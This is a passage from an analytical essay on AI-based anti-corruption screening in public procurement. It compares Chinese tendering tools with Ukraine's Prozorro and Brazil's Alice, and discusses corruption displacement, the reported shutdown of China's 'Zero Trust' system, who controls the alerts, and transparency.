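In Slovakia, the average number of bids per tender rose from 2.3 in 2009 to 3.6 in 2011 after the government introduced electronic procurement and began publishing tenders on one website. Other changes during that period may have contributed to the rise. The number of bids would also be a poor measure of success in China, where a bid-rigging ring can supply as many cover bids as it needs. According to Manso, more than 300 entities took part in some Chinese land auctions in 2021, but they represented only about 30 developers.

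Ukraine's Prozorro is probably the best-known electronic procurement system. Civil society groups, experts and the government began developing it in 2014, and it now includes AI-based risk assessment. OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* reports that over 30,000 people a year use its analytical tools and that policy changes based on these tools have saved 250 million euros since 2021. That is about 1.2% of the 21 billion euros in transactions that the tools covered in 2023 alone. The figures come from Prozorro's own website, and the OECD does not explain how the savings were calculated. Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 also changed what Ukraine bought and how, which makes simple comparisons over time hard to interpret.

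Alice, a system run by Brazil's federal Comptroller General's Office, is closer to what the Chinese guidelines call for. It checks tender notices, bids and contracts for about 40 types of risk. In 2023 it analysed nearly 191,000 purchases and triggered 203 audits. Between 2019 and 2022 its alerts led officials to suspend or cancel tenders worth around 1.5 billion euros. The average audit now takes eight days, down from 400.

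These figures show that Alice is fast and widely used, and that officials act on its alerts. But suspending a tender doesn't necessarily save money, because the agency may correct a mistake and then pay the same price. Hefei and Guangzhou could probably match Alice's speed, but to have the same effect on tenders, they would also need a body with the power and the will to stop a tender.

There is little research on tools like Alice. Odilla (2023) drew on interviews and documents to examine 31 Brazilian anti-corruption initiatives that use AI, and noted that empirical analysis of such systems was still lacking. The OECD also found little dedicated research on AI in public procurement.

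### Does corruption move elsewhere?

A system that reduces corruption in the tenders it checks could still leave total corruption unchanged if the corruption moves elsewhere. Dávid-Barrett and Fazekas (2018) measured this displacement in *Anti-corruption interventions in development aid*, which studied a 2003 World Bank rule requiring wider advertising and closer oversight of the tenders it funded. They compared similar tenders before and after the change, using two decades of data from more than 100 developing countries.

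| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tenders with a single bidder | 22.4% | 18.7% |
| Average number of bidders | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Repeat winners | 71.8% | 65.4% |
| Purchases through non-competitive procedures | 7.3% | 9.6% |
| Single bidding within those procedures | 67% | 81% |

The first three rows show an improvement, but buyers also moved purchases to procedures that the reform did not cover and ran those procedures less competitively than before. If the first row covers only competitive tenders, the share of all purchases with a single bidder fell only from 25.7% to 24.7%, so this shift cancelled most of the gain. Foreign companies, which usually have fewer local connections, lost two percentage points of market share. Dávid-Barrett and Fazekas concluded that the net effect may have been close to zero.

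Other studies found similar responses. When the Indonesian government audited village road projects more often, less money went missing, but officials' relatives got more of the work. In another study, audits led buyers to hold fewer auctions and award more contracts directly.

In China, corrupt officials could move their deals to before the tender. A procurement official told Chen about a private dinner at which city leaders mentioned a coming construction project to a company owner and agreed to give it to him. Junior officials then arranged an open tender with fake competitors. They chose an open tender because auditors more often check contracts awarded without one. If AI makes open tenders riskier, such officials may split contracts, claim an emergency or find another way to avoid a tender.

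Pressure from senior officials is also hard to record. The junior officials in that story may never have received a written instruction, and their tender document would show only the conditions they wrote. After the award, the winner can sell the job on, use cheaper materials or ask for more money. Dávid-Barrett and Fazekas had no contract-level data on this stage, so their estimate could not include any corruption that moved there.

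Supporters of AI reply that linked records can expose corruption at these stages too. Such records exposed the split road contract in Wugang, although neither half had gone through compulsory open tendering. Wang says that linked data can also reveal when the company doing the work is not the one that won the contract. According to Lü, a model that monitors payments in Guilin traced unusual transactions between a former deputy bureau director and a contractor while the contractor was settling its bill.

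A case in the editors' notes to Wang's interview shows what such records might contain. A deputy county Party secretary helped a businessman win construction projects in return for half the profit. To disguise this, the official's nephew pretended to invest 760,000 yuan. The businessman soon returned the money, but the nephew still received 2 million yuan in "profits". The notes do not describe how investigators found out. Software with access to the bank records could have flagged profits paid to an investor who had already taken his money back.

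The reply is convincing when a corrupt deal leaves evidence such as a payment, a contract or a change of builder. It is less convincing when a bribe is paid later in cash or a leader only gives a spoken hint. The effect on total corruption also depends on how difficult the alternatives are. After Serbia began requiring officials to get permission to avoid an open tender, the share of non-competitive procedures fell from 28% in 2012 to 5% in 2014. This suggests that governments can block at least one of these alternatives.

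A Chinese evaluation would therefore have to follow all public contracts, including those without a tender. It should check whether, after a city installs the tools, more construction contracts fall just below the 4 million yuan threshold for compulsory tendering and more companies raise their prices after winning. If a company bids 19 million yuan and collects 22 million after changes, the winning price does not show what the project cost the buyer.

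### The fate of "Zero Trust"

Some of the governments monitored by an earlier Chinese system reportedly switched it off. Stephen Chen reported in *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* (*South China Morning Post*, 2019) that the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Party's discipline inspectors had developed the system together, and that 30 counties and cities had tried it. Most were poor and remote, and one researcher said they were chosen to avoid large-scale resistance.

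Zero Trust could draw on more than 150 government databases. It looked for signs such as a sudden rise in an official's savings, a new car, or a bid for a government contract in the name of a relative or friend. It then estimated the probability of corruption and alerted the authorities if that probability passed a threshold. It could also use satellite images to check whether a village had built a road it had received money for.

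The system had caught 8,721 officials since 2012. Most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment, and an inspector in Ningxiang, Hunan, said the aim was to "save" officials at an early stage. It is hard to judge whether the total is high or low. China disciplined more than 1.4 million people over roughly the same period, and the trial covered about 1% of the country's administrative area, so if cases were spread evenly by area, about 14,000 would have fallen within the trial. But remote counties have fewer officials, and the 8,721 excludes people whom inspectors caught by other means. Nobody compared the 30 trial places with similar places without the system, so the figure does not show whether corruption fell.

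Researchers on the project said Mayang County, Huaihua and Li County, all in Hunan, had stopped using the system. None of the local authorities answered the newspaper's questions. One researcher remarked that the governments "may not feel quite comfortable" with the system, which is the only evidence for the headline's suggestion that it was too effective.

The newspaper's report also contains other possible reasons. Some officials questioned whether the system could legally use sensitive databases. It was poor at explaining how it reached a conclusion, so inspectors had to verify each result themselves. An inspector in Xiushui County, Jiangxi, said no officials gave up their data willingly, though they usually did under pressure.

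The tendering tools should meet less resistance because they mostly examine companies' documents and eight central agencies back them. That advantage will shrink if officials connect the tools to data on their colleagues' families and bank accounts, which is also the data most likely to expose a bribe.

### Who controls the system

Supporters such as Lü expect machines to limit favours and local protection. A program can apply the same rule to the mayor's friend as to a stranger, and a provincial platform can examine a county's tenders without waiting for the county to report a problem. U4's *Harnessing artificial intelligence (AI) for anti-corruption*, a review by a Norwegian anti-corruption centre, partly agrees, because automation removes some of the steps at which an official could ask for a bribe. But automation also removes people who might have noticed a mistake or a manipulated system.

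In the introduction to his translation of Lü's essay, Cowhig objects that results always depend on who controls the data and who decides what counts as abnormal. Both are easy to influence. A bureau can leave out its contract changes or submit them late. Whoever sets the threshold for unusual marks can choose a gap of 20 points instead of ten, so a bribed evaluator whose marks differ from the panel's by 15 points will no longer trigger an alert.

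Past cases can also distort the criteria without anyone intending it. Brazil's MARA system gave civil servants individual corruption scores based on previous convictions. U4 reports that critics objected that it had learned only from people who were caught. It may therefore have concentrated on agencies with strong internal controls and overlooked those with weaker ones. A Chinese model trained on solved cases could likewise learn the methods of small builders and miss those of well-connected state companies. Chen found that suspicious tenders tended to favour local and state-owned companies, as well as less productive ones.

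The most important decision is whether to pursue an alert. Local discipline inspectors answer both to the inspectorate above them and to the local Party committee, whose leaders may have wanted the contract to go to a particular company. If those leaders can see every alert, the system could even help them by showing which deals they need to hide better.

Sending alerts straight to the province would make this harder, but it would also give more power to provincial and central officials, who have friends and rivals of their own. Stefanie Kam, in RSIS's *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (2025), argues that aligning AI with the Party's political norms could centralise power while making the campaign more efficient. Lü and the critics can both be right, because a central system may weaken a county's protection of its own companies while leaving higher officials unchecked.

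### What outsiders can see

Much of the tendering process is public. Chen built her database from public records that included bidders' names, prices and scores, though inconsistent formats made the work difficult. A university or newspaper with enough patience could run its own screens on such data. But the public generally cannot see the alerts, the thresholds or officials' reasons for dropping a lead, so a losing bidder can object to a result without learning that software had flagged the winner.

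Reporters depend heavily on what officials choose to release. Liu Baoqi could describe the Nan County scheme in detail because investigators had already solved the case and were willing to talk. There is no similar account of an alert that officials ignored.

Prozorro is much more open. Its public module has 49 dashboards covering every stage of procurement, with risk indicators that anyone can look up. If an agency ignores a warning, a journalist or a competitor can ask why.

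Two Chinese studies suggest that openness has effects in China too. Wu Wei, Wang Min and Cao Chang (2025) studied a policy that made government buyers publish their purchasing plans in advance. Using data from 2017 to 2022 and the staggered start of the pilots, they found that the policy increased competition from companies in other regions. The effect was stronger where procurement was more tightly supervised and local government was more digital. They measured competition rather than corruption, but corrupt local deals are often meant to exclude outside companies.

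*What Makes Local Governments in Autocracies Accountable* (Berkowitz, Lu and Wu, 2023) studied a more general reform. In 2012 the central government required 100 pilot counties to publish 385 items of information on standardised websites, where residents could also post complaints. The value of mismanaged public funds in these counties fell by 16% of a standard deviation relative to other counties. So did companies' spending on business entertainment, which the study used as a sign of bribery. On a bell curve, a fall of this size would move an average county from the 50th percentile to about the 44th.

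The provinces did not choose the pilot counties at random, but the researchers adjusted for the selection rules and for anti-corruption inspections. The websites also gave higher levels of government more information, so public pressure may explain only part of the effect. Still, this evidence is better than any yet available for the AI tools, and the measure it concerns gave information to residents as well as officials.

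Publishing all of the software's alert thresholds would help bid riggers stay below them. But a trading centre could publish yearly totals for each county, showing the number of alerts the software raised and the numbers that officials confirmed and dismissed. It could also release the details of closed cases after a delay. Bid riggers would learn little from the totals, but a local reporter could see if a county had dismissed all of its alerts.
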